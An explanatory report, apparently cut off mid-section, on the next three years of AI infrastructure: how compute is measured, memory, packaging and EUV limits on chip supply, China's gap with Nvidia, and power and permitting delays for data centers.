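# The next three years of AI infrastructure: chip supply, the cost of running models, and continuous training

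## What is AI infrastructure, and how is it measured?

AI infrastructure is the equipment and software that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. It includes specialized chips, the buildings that house and cool them, the power supply, the programs that send work to the chips, and the pipelines that prepare training data. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the rules for calculating with them. Most of the infrastructure exists to do these calculations quickly for many people at once. Spending on AI infrastructure will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute whose databases supply many of the publicly available figures on the subject.

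### From a question to the power supply

When someone types a 100-word question into a chatbot, the text goes to a data center, where a program splits it into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the question is about 130 tokens long. The tokens go to a serving engine, the software between the user and the chips. According to *AI inference*, a reference page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the engine schedules requests, manages memory, batches work and runs the calculations on one or more accelerators. Batching means handling several people's requests in the same pass, which wastes less of the chip's capacity.

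An accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, is a package of several chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. It contains a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed the processor data quickly. A manufacturing step called advanced packaging joins them in one unit. Running a trained model is called inference. The accelerator first processes the whole question (prefill), then generates the answer token by token (decode). Ostrovsky reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) that one answer takes around 100 trillion calculations.

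Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. AI agents use substantially more energy than chatbots because they process more input, reason for longer and produce more output.

Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. In modern data centers, liquid coolant runs through metal plates in the server racks and transfers the heat to water, which releases it outdoors. According to Ostrovsky, less than half of a site's power goes to the chips, and cooling takes a good part of the rest. The power comes from the grid or, where a grid connection would take too long, from gas turbines beside the building.

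### Training on the same machines

Before the model could answer anything, it had to be trained. In training, accelerators run the model on enormous amounts of data and adjust its weights a little at a time. Engineers save the weights at intervals, and the company can test and release any of these saved versions, called checkpoints. The chatbot in the example runs on one checkpoint. Ostrovsky estimates that a recent large training run took around 10²⁶ calculations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many.

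A data pipeline supplies a training run by gathering text and other material, filtering it and converting it into tokens. Part of this is ordinary computing, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own training material by trying tasks, and training then adjusts the model toward the behavior that earned a higher reward. Each attempt requires inference, so a training run now includes a serving system, and both need accelerators.

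Companies divide one pool of machines between these uses. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For the three developers that Ostrovsky compares, the final training runs of released models took less than a quarter of research and development computing, and experiments and unreleased models took the rest. A developer can move much of its capacity from one use to the other, but it may have no control over capacity that a cloud company runs to sell the developer's model to its own customers.

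### Operations, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

The basic unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. People use the word "compute", confusingly, for both the number of FLOP, which is a quantity of work, and FLOP per second, which is a speed. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second when it works with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process but less precise than longer formats. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 1,600 years on one H100, or about six days on 100,000 of them. Real runs take longer because chips do not sustain their rated speed.

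To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the method: divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the unit uses only the specified peak speed, it leaves out memory speed and how well chips exchange data, both of which matter a great deal in inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that takes them into account. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, on this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold.

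Gigawatts measure the electrical power that the equipment can draw, which is what a utility or a planning office needs to know. They are a poor guide to computing power because newer chips do more computing per watt. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), one gigawatt for computing equipment supports about 690,000 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's later GB200 chips to provide about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its H100-equivalents more than quadrupled. In Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, the Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic is the second largest site in the world by power, but OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has more H100-equivalents.

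The effect is largest for China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China about 5% of the world's AI computing power in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest AI data center, has almost 1,200 per megawatt.

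Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The 5% figure is the better measure of what China can train and run, though it may overstate the performance of China's hardware. The rated speed of Huawei's chips "may not reflect real-world performance", according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But the figure also leaves out smuggled chips. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI figures in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of another 660,000 smuggled in, which would raise China's share to about 9%. The choice of which chips to count can therefore change China's share nearly as much as the choice of unit.

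### Ten gigawatts or thirty?

Two totals for the world's AI power capacity around the start of 2026 both trace back to Epoch AI. The lower one, "over 10 GW", comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 8, 2026) and counts only the rated power of the chips. The higher one, about 30 GW, covers whole data centers, including servers, networking and cooling, as AIgazine's *AI Data Center Power Hits 30 GW* explains. Europe 2031 also uses the 30 GW figure.

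A whole facility draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it, so 10 gigawatts of chips implies about 20 gigawatts in total. Most of the remaining gap between 20 and 30 gigawatts is probably due to different cut-off dates. The January count was a little over 15 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. Increasing the 10 gigawatts by a third and then doubling it gives about 27, which is close enough to 30 given how rough these estimates are.

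Epoch AI's survey of individual sites adds two more totals, which look as if they contradict the others:

| Figure | Date | What it covers | Power counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 GW | January 2026 | Chips sold worldwide by five large designers | Chips only |
| About 30 GW | Start of 2026 | AI data centers worldwide | Whole facilities |
| 15.7 GW | November 2026 | 99 large AI sites | Computing equipment |
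| 20.4 GW | November 2026 | The same 99 sites | Whole facilities |

The site survey is more recent than the 30-gigawatt estimate but gives a lower total because it covers only part of the world's AI computing power. In September 2026, its 86 sites held an estimated 44% of that power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. All four figures are capacities, and the surveyed sites typically draw 60–80% of theirs on average. Totals for "data centers" without the word "AI" also include the machines behind ordinary websites and business software. In one scenario in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?*, AI facilities do not catch up with other data centers until 2030.

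### How much computing power the world has

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It estimates that 12 to 16 million were running at that date, because suppliers record a sale when they deliver, often to a company that assembles servers, and installation takes further weeks or months. Most of its estimates of chip sales have a 90% interval whose upper end is about twice the lower end.

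The stock is everything sold so far, and additions are what is sold in a given year or quarter. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 of the 20 million were sold that year. The last quarter added about 4.5 million, based on the shipments in Voronoi's *Ranked*. If quarterly sales had stayed at that level, the stock would still have nearly doubled during 2026. Available computing power can therefore keep growing quickly even when chip sales slow down.

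Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions to the stock of AI chips have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extrapolating at that pace from the fourth quarter of 2025 gives a stock of a little over 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of September 2026. Google's chips fit this estimate well, rising from 976,000 H100-equivalents added in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 2 million in the third quarter of 2026.

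The main hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data center companies, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Together they owned an estimated 71% of the stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the heaviest users, rent nearly all of the hardware they use, so a table of owners doesn't show who is training which models.

### Why three years is a useful horizon

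The parts of this system change at very different speeds. Serving software can improve within months, so SemiAnalysis runs its speed tests continuously. Its *About InferenceX* says fixed benchmarks "quickly become obsolete".

Chips take longer to come into use. Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator is sold about ten weeks after its processor wafer is finished, with packaging starting about eight weeks before the sale. It allows another six weeks to six months between sale and operation, so an accelerator made from a wafer finished in mid-January would start running between May and September.

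The largest data centers typically go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes projects with timelines from just over one year to about 3.6 years. Using gas turbines, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a smaller, 140-megawatt site online in 122 days. A chip factory takes years to build and equip, so one that breaks ground in December 2026 can add little to chip supply before 2029.

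Much of the supply for 2027 and 2028 therefore follows from commitments that companies have already made. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips. Meta expects to open the 1.7-gigawatt first phase of a new data center by early 2028, and Epoch AI projects that Huawei's Horinger site will double its power by the first quarter of 2028. Orders can still slip and sites can still fail to get power, but nobody can build a new factory in time to change supply much in those two years. Decisions still open in December 2026 begin to affect supply in 2029. A forecast from December 2026 to the end of 2029 can so rely on visible construction for most of that period, though the software running on the hardware may change many times before it ends.

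## How fast can the supply of AI chips grow through 2029?

An AI accelerator needs parts from several factories, and the scarcest part limits how many can be built. In December 2026 that part is probably memory. Later in the decade it will probably be the most advanced processor wafers, because only one company makes the machines that print their circuits. Forecasters who start from these limits expect AI computing power to keep growing through 2029, but more slowly each year.

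### How three parts make one chip

A processor starts on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of a circuit. Each copy, once cut out, is called a die. Dies can't be much larger than 850 square millimeters, so designers put several into one accelerator. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced wafers.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. TSMC places the dies and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a layer of silicon with much denser wiring than a circuit board. TSMC calls this packaging process CoWoS. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large dies with eight stacks of HBM.

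To find the possible output, divide the supply of each part by the amount that one chip needs, and take the smallest result. For a chip like Blackwell:

accelerators = the smallest of (dies ÷ 2), (HBM stacks ÷ 8) and (packaging slots)

Suppose in one quarter suppliers can deliver 2 million good dies, 6.4 million HBM stacks and 900,000 packaging slots. The dies are enough for 1 million accelerators and the packaging for 900,000, but the memory limits output to 800,000. If TSMC doubled its production of dies, output would still be 800,000, and 2.4 million dies would sit in storage. Doubling the memory instead would raise output to 900,000, the most the packaging allows.

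The amount of memory per chip can change, though. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra was first reported to have a terabyte of memory, but according to newer reports, Nvidia is considering as little as 192 gigabytes because memory is so scarce. Computing power can also grow faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were faster.

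### Packaging, then memory, then wafers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each part the four leading US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) use. In late 2024 and early 2025, they used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output, and packaging limited chip production. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity. It doesn't publish figures, but trade estimates in Epoch AI's analysis put capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

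The supply of memory tightened as the packaging shortage eased. The four designers absorbed all the HBM freed up when new US export controls cut off China, which had been a large buyer. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as its earlier H200, and Google's newest TPU also needs more than its predecessor. By the second half of 2025 the four were using nearly all the HBM in the world.

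Their spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Memory made up roughly half of component costs at the start of 2024 and about two thirds by the end of 2025.

Processor wafers constrained supply less than HBM and CoWoS did. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, and most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. A designer could get more wafers by outbidding a phone maker, but had to wait for new capacity to get more HBM or CoWoS.

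A share above 90% doesn't prove a shortage, because factories make HBM and CoWoS packages almost entirely for AI chips, and AI chip designers would buy nearly all of them even if supply were plentiful. The behavior of buyers is better evidence. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and some large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

Epoch AI expects memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027 and advanced wafers to become a more serious one after that, partly because Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to TSMC's newer 3-nanometer process. By contrast, the energy data company Enverus named packaging as the main near-term limit in June 2026, according to *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026). Cyprus Mail reports that the research firm Omdia expects memory, advanced wafers and packaging all to stay short until at least 2027, with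 TSMC's packaging lines already full and its 2- and 3-nanometer production largely reserved (*AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says*).

Full packaging lines are consistent with Epoch AI's view. If suppliers expand all three parts at roughly the same rate, every factory can run at capacity even though only one part limits output. Based on prices, that part appears to be memory.

### Will the memory shortage get worse?

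A standard 16-gigabit DRAM chip cost $8.70 on contract in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects conditions to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and doesn't know when supply will catch up with demand. Michael Dell told investors in September 2026 that the chip shortage would probably be worse in 2027 (Burke, 2026, *Dell CEO Michael Dell*). Intel's Lip-Bu Tan gave a similar warning about memory (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*).

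The market research firm TrendForce expects prices to keep rising, though more slowly. Its September 30 forecast has contract prices for conventional DRAM rising another 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, and it considers the market undersupplied, according to Swain (2026), in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*.

The most alarming forecasts come from companies that sell memory:

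| Forecaster | Sells memory? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Yes | Shortage until 2030 |
| Micron | Yes | 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026 |
| Team Group (memory modules) | Yes | Worst until mid-2027; balance in late 2028 at the earliest |
| Michael Dell | Buys it for computers and servers | 2027 probably worse than 2026 |
| Lip-Bu Tan, Intel | No, sells processors | 2027 could be worse than 2026 |
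| TrendForce | No, sells market research | Prices still rising in late 2026, but more slowly |

Sellers gain if customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts. Team Group's gross margin rose from 42.8% to 49.3% in one quarter. Dell also has an interest in customers fearing a shortage, because it passes higher costs on and its chief executive thinks tight supply helps it against competitors. Tan has less reason to exaggerate, because expensive memory raises the price of laptops with Intel processors.

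The contracts are stronger evidence of demand than the speeches. Micron has committed more than 75% of its 2027 output, much of it under agreements that require customers to pay even if they no longer want the memory. SK Hynix has sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements. Buyers sometimes order more than they need during a shortage, which makes demand look larger than it is, but Dell says his company sees no sign of that.

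A shortage in 2027 therefore looks very likely, and the disagreement is about 2028 and later. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and points out that memory-chip booms have always ended when new supply arrived. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also identifies overcapacity as a risk.

The price of ordinary memory can be a misleading guide to AI chip supply, because memory makers cut HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same kind of wafers and have moved capacity from ordinary DRAM to HBM. The research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall 16.7% in 2026. Part of the shortage phone buyers face is due to memory going to AI instead. This shift can continue only while there is memory left to divert, and Team Group's chief executive says AI servers and business customers already use most of the world's DRAM.

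### The EUV ceiling

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis considers clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, the main limit on wafer production in 2026 and 2027, according to Longport. After that, he expects the limit to be the machines inside them. The most advanced processors and memory need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In a March 2026 interview, Patel argued that ASML would be the biggest constraint on AI computing power by 2030.

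The figures in this paragraph are from Kandek (2026). One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometer wafers, 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. EUV machines print the finest layers of a chip, and each pass prints one layer on one wafer. A gigawatt of chips takes about 2 million passes, which is a year's work for about 3.5 machines. About 300 machines are in use, and ASML ships around 70 a year, which may rise to a little over 100 by 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 700 machines could produce about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

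Europe 2031 assumes that the world will have about 700 machines by 2031, and calculates that they could produce at most 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI computing power in total over the six years from 2026. This is consistent with a fleet that grows evenly from 300 to 700 machines. Such a fleet would average 500 machines, which would produce about 860 gigawatts in six years at 3.5 machine-years per gigawatt. If AI gets half of the machines' time, the range falls to 390 to 430 gigawatts.

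The assumption that AI gets half of the world's EUV passes matters more than the number of machines. Europe 2031 calls the resulting limit conservative, but Enverus estimates that AI used only 20–25% of passes in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. Enverus argues that long-standing customers have already committed to most of the existing capacity, so AI must grow mainly through new machines. At 30%, the six-year total would be only about 235 to 260 gigawatts. Enverus is probably too cautious. AI companies have already outbid phone and PC makers for memory, much of which also needs EUV, and nothing prevents them from doing the same for processor wafers as old contracts run out. But AI's share will reach half only if they outbid enough of the other buyers.

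ASML plans to raise its capacity to build standard EUV machines by about 30% in 2027, according to Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*. Starting from 70 machines a year, that would add about 20, which could eventually make about 6 gigawatts of AI chips a year. ASML's suppliers and the wait for clean rooms limit how quickly those machines can come into use.

TSMC aims to begin production with a 1.6-nanometer process by 2028 and a 1.4-nanometer process by 2029. It is also enlarging its packages. In 2026 they reach 5.5 times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, rising to 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. Going by area alone, a standard wafer fits at most 15 packages of the 2026 size, but only 5 of the 2028 size. Each package will hold much more computing power, but TSMC will need more packaging wafers to make the same number of accelerators,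 so packaging could become the bottleneck again.

Neither change affects the gigawatt ceiling much. But both increase the computing power per gigawatt, so total computing power can grow faster than the EUV argument seems to imply.

### What the forecasts add up to

Europe 2031 projects about 370 gigawatts of AI computing power worldwide by 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026. In its projection, yearly growth slows from 3.4-fold in the past to about 2.2-fold in 2026 and 1.25-fold by 2031.

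If growth instead stayed at 2.2-fold, the total would pass 700 gigawatts at the end of 2029 and reach about 3,400 at the end of 2031, close to the average output of all the world's power stations in 2025. The table compares these totals with the EUV limits, counting the 30 gigawatts that already existed and letting the number of machines grow evenly:

| Assumption | End of 2029 | End of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
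| Growth stays at 2.2-fold a year | about 700 GW | about 3,400 GW |
| All EUV capacity makes AI chips | about 525 GW | 810–900 GW |
| Half of it does | about 280 GW | 420–460 GW |
| 30% of it does | about 180 GW | 265–290 GW |
| Europe 2031's projection | about 220 GW | 373 GW |

The 220-gigawatt figure comes from a smooth curve through Europe 2031's other figures. The EUV rows are slightly too high for 2029, because months pass between printing a wafer and switching on the finished chip. On Patel's numbers, 2.2-fold growth can't last until the end of 2029, even if every EUV machine is used for AI.

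Europe 2031's projection builds on work by the AI Futures Project, so it is not an independent estimate. In April 2025 that forecasting group expected 435 gigawatts by 2030. An earlier draft of Europe 2031's forecast gives the group's revised figure, 300 gigawatts by 2030, and explains that 373 comes from extending the group's curve by one year. In July 2026 the group published a new scenario. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) introduces it without giving any figures for computing power. The scenario is also a recommendation, in which the US and Chinese governments deliberately delay superintelligence, so it doesn't directly replace the old forecast.

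Europe 2031 says growth has observably slowed, citing Epoch AI's data on chip power. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of computing power were growing roughly 6-fold a year in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant, and they may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not yet appeared in its sales figures. So the clear slowdown is the end of the 2023 rush. The sales trend neither confirms nor refutes the expectation that growth will fall well below 2-fold, which rests on the argument about EUV machines.

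Enverus is much more pessimistic. Its base case, according to Haubert, is that 25 gigawatts of AI chips will be produced in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. Europe 2031's figures imply that the world will add about 70 gigawatts in 2031. Part of the gap may be because Europe 2031 counts whole data centers and not only chips, but Enverus's figure still looks low. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. These would draw about 15 gigawatts at the average efficiency of the chips sold before 2026, and somewhat less at the efficiency of newer ones. Nvidia supplies only a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, so total production in 2026 may already be close to the bottom of Enverus's range for 2030.

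### China's chip gap

China faces different limits because it can't buy EUV machines and makes little HBM. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's full analysis puts Huawei's output at about 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 5.9 million much faster chips from Nvidia.

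Memory is Huawei's biggest constraint. Of its 1.5 million chips, about 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Another 430,000 use HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the export controls or smuggled in during 2025. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and the remaining 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but expects the stockpile to run out in 2026 in any case.

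With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, a combined gap of nearly 200-fold. By 2028 Chinese memory makers will have narrowed the HBM gap to about 11-fold, but Nvidia will get about 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, so the total gap will still be around 100-fold. More memory will help Huawei less and less unless its processors also improve, and its manufacturer, SMIC, can't match TSMC's newer processes.

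Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory speed, where its output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Smuggling could raise the share further, but only at an implausible scale. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

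Chinese customers want more AI chips than Huawei can make, so in September 2026 the company shelved plans to sell them abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on Huawei's production, according to TechNode (2026). That is at least half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

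Huawei's data center at Horinger gives an idea of what China has built so far. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate how much heat the cooling units could remove, and from that how much power the equipment inside could use. Blurred colors around some of the fans showed that they were turning. The images can't show the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred the types from Huawei's sales about four months before each building opened.

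The central estimate for the Horinger site is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The central estimate is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and the top of the interval is about an eighth. Yet a broad search of Chinese sites found only two others that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when a building for up to 100,000 of Huawei's newer chips should open.

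China is much further behind the United States in AI computing power than in data center capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds, against 56 in the United States. Using customs records and Chinese production data, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

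This makes Europe 2031's forecast of China's AI power capacity hard to accept without further assumptions. China's share of the world total would rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031, which would mean adding more than 50 gigawatts. Filling that capacity would take nearly 20 million H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency, after setting aside power for cooling. With Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million a year by 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory production, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. Without a rise on that scale, China would have to import most of the chips.

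## Will electricity, buildings and finance keep up with the chips?

An accelerator needs a building, electricity and cooling before it can run. So far, the companies that buy most of the chips have found enough of all three, but they wait longer for power than they used to and depend more on outside investors. Electricity shortages will probably delay many individual projects through 2029 without stopping the overall expansion. Finance is harder to predict, because lenders can change their minds within weeks.

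### From a plot of land to a running data center

A developer first needs land, permits and a source of power. According to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis from SemiAnalysis, a project starts to look credible once the developer has two of these, and preferably all three. The developer then orders electrical and cooling equipment, puts up the building, installs and tests the equipment, and brings in the servers. Many of these steps overlap, so the times that Knuhtsen and colleagues give don't add up to a total:

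| Step | How long it can take |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | 7–10 years in several metropolitan areas |
| Main product lines of large electrical manufacturers | 3–4 years |
| Most other critical equipment | More than a year |
| A first 50-megawatt building, done quickly | 10–11 months |
| Land purchase to delivery | Sometimes more than 4 years |

The grid connection is usually the slowest step, because the utility has to study whether its lines and substations can carry the load and then build whatever is missing. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects in connection queues worldwide, including power plants and batteries as well as data centers. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects could connect in the near term with better grid technology and more flexible rules.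 Under a flexible connection, a data center gets power sooner if it agrees to use less when the grid is under strain.

Developers also face a long wait for transformers, which convert the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. One part alone now takes three to five years to arrive. New factories will shorten the wait only slowly. In September 2025, Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in Virginia that it doesn't expect to open until 2028. Large buyers avoid the queue by ordering before they finish designing a site and by paying in advance, which smaller developers often can't afford.

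Developers can also generate their own power, usually from natural gas. But turbines are scarce too, because only a few foundries can make the heat-resistant alloys and blades, as Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency* explains. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* calculates that onsite gas plants need 30–70% more capacity than the demand they serve. An AI data center's power use can also swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, and batteries smooth out these swings.

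The IEA expects data centers to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas power by 2030, but doubts that onsite gas is faster for the industry as a whole. Knuhtsen and colleagues are more optimistic, and report that hyperscalers and AI labs are giving up on the grid one after another. A company that already has turbines can move very quickly, as xAI did when it brought a site online in 122 days, but one that orders them in December 2026 has to wait for delivery and gains much less.

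The shell of a data center goes up fairly fast. In March 2025 DataOne, a developer with no previous data centers in the US, planned to finish the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius in four months. It built the shell very quickly, using prefabricated parts. Late deliveries then delayed the project by two months, and the electrical and cooling systems took far longer to install than the shell took to build. Satellite images from mid-December showed workers still installing half of the cooling units. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that DataOne finished in January or February 2026, which is still very fast by industry standards.

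The table shows four years or more, while Epoch AI's figure for the largest sites is under two years, probably because the two are measured from different starting points. Hyperscalers buy land in many places and start arranging power and permits long before anyone clears the ground.

### How a New Mexico campus slipped to 2029

Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure have plenty of money for their planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, but they can't get gas to it. They first planned to build two gas-fired power systems, each emitting just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter pollution rules apply. State regulators calculated that the systems could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After receiving about 7,155 public comments, the regulators ordered a hearing and moved their target date for a decision from April to July 2026.

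Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons. Fuel cells also need gas, but the site has no pipeline, and the state had already refused to let one cross its land. In May federal regulators began a full review of the route and demanded an alternative that avoids state land, but the pipeline company says no workable alternative exists. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the first capacity in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it in 2029.

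### Were half of the data centers planned for 2026 late?

In April 2026 Bloomberg published figures from the research firm Sightline Climate showing that only about 5 of the roughly 12 gigawatts of data centers due to open in the United States that year were under construction. Within days other outlets reported that half of the year's data centers faced delay or cancellation.

SemiAnalysis disagreed. Between about December 2025 and June 2026, it changed its end-of-2026 forecast by only about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build for themselves in North America and by less than 5% for those that developers build and lease out.

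According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, Sightline mostly tracks large announced projects and accepts the developers' dates. SemiAnalysis checks local filings and satellite images for each site, and leaves a project out of its near-term forecast if the developer lacks power, permits or equipment. The two methods can give very different answers even when both are accurate. Suppose developers announce 20 gigawatts for one year, but an analyst who has checked every site expects only 10 to open. If 9.8 gigawatts open, about half of the announced capacity has missed its date, but the analyst's forecast was off by only 2%.

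SemiAnalysis and Sightline also disagree about how much capacity is under construction in the US. Using satellite images, SemiAnalysis counts more than 5 gigawatts for the two largest hyperscalers alone, which would make Sightline's national total much too low.

SemiAnalysis sells its forecast to investors, so it has a reason to disparage a rival's. An unchanged forecast can also be wrong. Knuhtsen and colleagues predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of 2026, and they count this as a success. But they wrote that in June, and the figure only matched CoreWeave's own target. Better evidence comes from Denton, Texas, where satellite images showed several buildings without cooling units, and SemiAnalysis warned clients of a delay before CoreWeave, the tenant, reported its earnings.

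The site-by-site count is more convincing for capacity due within a year, because a building that will open in a few months is already visible from above. Its advantage is much smaller for capacity due in 2028 and later, because most of those sites are still empty land.

Texas has the largest volume of doubtful projects. In April 2026 the state's grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the grid's record demand. Over 87% came from data centers, and SemiAnalysis considers 311 gigawatts of the total to be phantom demand. Speculative requests slowed when a new law required applicants to show that they controlled a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study.

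Similarly, Knuhtsen and colleagues think local opposition mostly stops projects that existed only on paper. Legislators in at least 12 states have proposed freezes on new data centers. The bill that got furthest, a statewide ban that Maine's governor vetoed, would have affected less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity.

### The IEA's projection looks too low

According to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, the IEA's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* projects that data centers worldwide will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. In April, the IEA had projected 950 for 2030. Data centers used 485 in 2025.

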